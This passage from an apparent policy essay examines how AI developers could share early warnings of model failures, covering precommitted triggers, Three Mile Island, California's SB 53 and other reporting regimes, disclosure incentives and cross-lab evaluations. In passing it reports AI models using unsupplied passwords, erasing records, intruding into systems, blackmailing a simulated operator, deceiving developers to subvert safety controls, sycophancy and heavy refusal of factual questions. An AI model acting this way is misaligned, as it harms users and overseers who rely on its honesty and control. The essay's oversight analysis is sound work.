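
One answer to Gwern is to decide in advance what to do about an ambiguous warning. B could write down in January that if any developer reports a model using a password nobody gave it, B will run a specified test within a week. When A's report comes in March, B doesn't have to debate whether the event is important just when it has the strongest motive to decide that it isn't.

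B can have good reason to act on a warning it doubts. Suppose the test takes one week of work, and finding the flaw too late would set B back 50 weeks. The test is worth running whenever the chance of finding a flaw in time exceeds 2%, so B can run it while thinking that A's failure was probably a minor bug. But if the measure is to withdraw a product, which would set B back 40 weeks, the chance has to exceed 80%. Preparation thus answers Gwern's objection well for measures that take little work, but B still has to be fairly sure before taking larger ones, and people will still disagree about what the event means.

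A failure can also be useful even if it doesn't persuade the public or politicians. Engineers can reconstruct it and test their own systems against it, as Anthropic did with a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. Aviation investigators work this way after accidents, even though everyone already agrees that crashes are bad.

Three Mile Island shows the risk of relying on rules made in advance. The plant's procedures required operators to close the backup valve if the pipe beyond the relief valve became hotter than 130°F. The Kemeny Commission found that the temperature had been well above that for weeks before the accident, and that the backup valve was still open. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. People stop noticing warnings that are always on. At OpenAI in June 2026, an internal alert also failed to stop the evaluation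 that led to the Hugging Face attack.

B's list of triggers would therefore have to be short, and one person would need the authority to act on it. People who report dangers also have to be careful, because if they present every odd output as a warning shot, developers will learn to ignore them and may then miss a serious report.

### Who must tell whom

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also submit reports.

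The threshold is high. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *CA SB53* defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, according to the National Law Review, but the statute requires that the deception occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

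The law covers disasters and a narrow class of deception, but the failures most useful as early warnings are milder. It would not cover A's erased sales records. It probably would not cover most of the 2026 intrusions either, since nobody is known to have been hurt and Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide their actions.

Even a qualifying report might not help B much. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, it has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. None of these requires a diagnosis. The state may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute doesn't list other developers as recipients, and the report is exempt from public-records requests.

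From 2027, developers will get some information about incidents from a yearly summary that California must publish. The summary will be aggregated and won't name developers, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Because it is yearly, a failure in February could take 11 months to appear. By then, rivals may well have caught up with the model that failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all caught up with Gemini 3 Pro within five months.

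Two other provisions could help people notice warnings. Large developers must send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law also protects employees who report safety violations. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, no group had special responsibility for handling employees' safety concerns.

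New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other serious harms. An event like the attack on Hugging Face seems more likely to qualify under the European code than under California's law.

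The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a government channel with China for communicating about AI incidents.

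| Channel | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does it reach other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Only through an anonymous yearly summary |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State authorities | 72 hours | No right to see reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | No right to see reports |
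| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Other member companies | Voluntary | Yes, if they are members |
| US–China channel | The two governments | No duty on companies | Only if a government passes it on |

The law therefore requires developers to report to authorities, while the one agreement designed to inform other developers is voluntary. It does not cover developers that have not joined, including the Chinese companies that produce many leading open-weight models. An authority that receives reports from several developers could notice a common flaw and warn the rest, but the NRC was in that position in 1978 and told no plants, even though one of its officials understood the problem.

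In the 2026 incidents, the warnings whose routes are publicly known went through OpenAI's announcement and private messages between Irregular and its customers, not through any of these channels.

### Reasons to stay silent

A has good reasons not to tell B about the sales records. The customer's lawyers could use a frank account in court, rivals could quote it to A's customers, and attackers could learn from it. Competition law also makes companies cautious about what they discuss with rivals.

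The benefits of disclosure go to other developers. Suppose that by telling them about a failure, A loses 10 units and each of its four rivals gains 5. The group is better off by 10 overall, even though A gains nothing. An agreement can make disclosure benefit every developer on average. If all five promise to disclose and each is equally likely to fail first, each can expect to lose 10 × 1/5 = 2 and gain 5 × 4/5 = 4 per failure.

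The agreement is less attractive to a developer whose model usually fails first. If its model fails first 60% of the time, the developer expects to lose 6 and gain only 2. In this example, joining stops being worthwhile once its model fails first more than a third of the time. A developer whose models reach new capabilities first may well be in that position, so the company with the most warnings to give could have the least reason to join. A legal duty would solve this problem better than a voluntary pact.

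California exempts these reports from public-records requests, which makes it safer for A to describe a failure honestly but also keeps the description from B. The state could pass on the technical part without naming A, but there are so few leading developers that others might guess which one it was.

How much disclosure helps attackers depends on the flaw. Anyone who learns the details of a working jailbreak can use it at once, as with Kaminsky's discovery, so developers have a strong reason to share it privately, fix it, and publish later. But attackers gain comparatively little from learning that a model tends to use stray passwords, and B needs a detailed account to look for the same habit. Keeping such failures secret mostly protects A's reputation.

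Private sharing works best with a fixed date for publication. The 2008 vendors kept their secret for more than three months, but the details leaked 13 days after the repairs came out, well before the planned date. Without a date, a developer can postpone both the repair and the announcement, and outsiders can't check whether it has done anything. When Google stayed silent in 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had acted.

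### Testing one another's models

Developers can exchange information before a failure occurs. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Some flaws appeared in both companies' models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model except o3, and every model it studied, including its own, sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

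An exchange like this gives each developer a fresh set of tests, which helps if its own tests miss something. It also runs the same tests on both companies' models, which is necessary for measuring the correlation r. But one exchange between two companies covers few models and soon goes out of date. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the results came out. The exercise also didn't show how models would behave when a test environment was accidentally open to the internet, which caused most of the trouble a year later.

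Someone outside the companies may also find a flaw first. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reports of AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a coordination centre that would send each report to every developer it might concern. The centre would do for AI models what the CERT Coordination Center did for name servers. Of the three proposals, the centre is the most relevant to B, because a researcher who finds a flaw in A's model may not know which other models have it, and may have no contact at the companies that make them.

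Outside evaluators who work within several companies could do some of the same work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to accept embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with access to test records might have found Anthropic's January intrusion months before the company did, if reading them was part of the job.

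How much these evaluators can help other developers will depend on their contracts. METR has examined both OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's incidents, so its staff may recognise a pattern that neither company can see alone. If confidentiality terms prevent an evaluator from warning another developer, the evaluator would know about the danger but be unable to act, much like the engineers who understood Davis-Besse. A useful contract would let the evaluator describe a flaw found at one company to other developers within a few days, without revealing that company's methods or model details.
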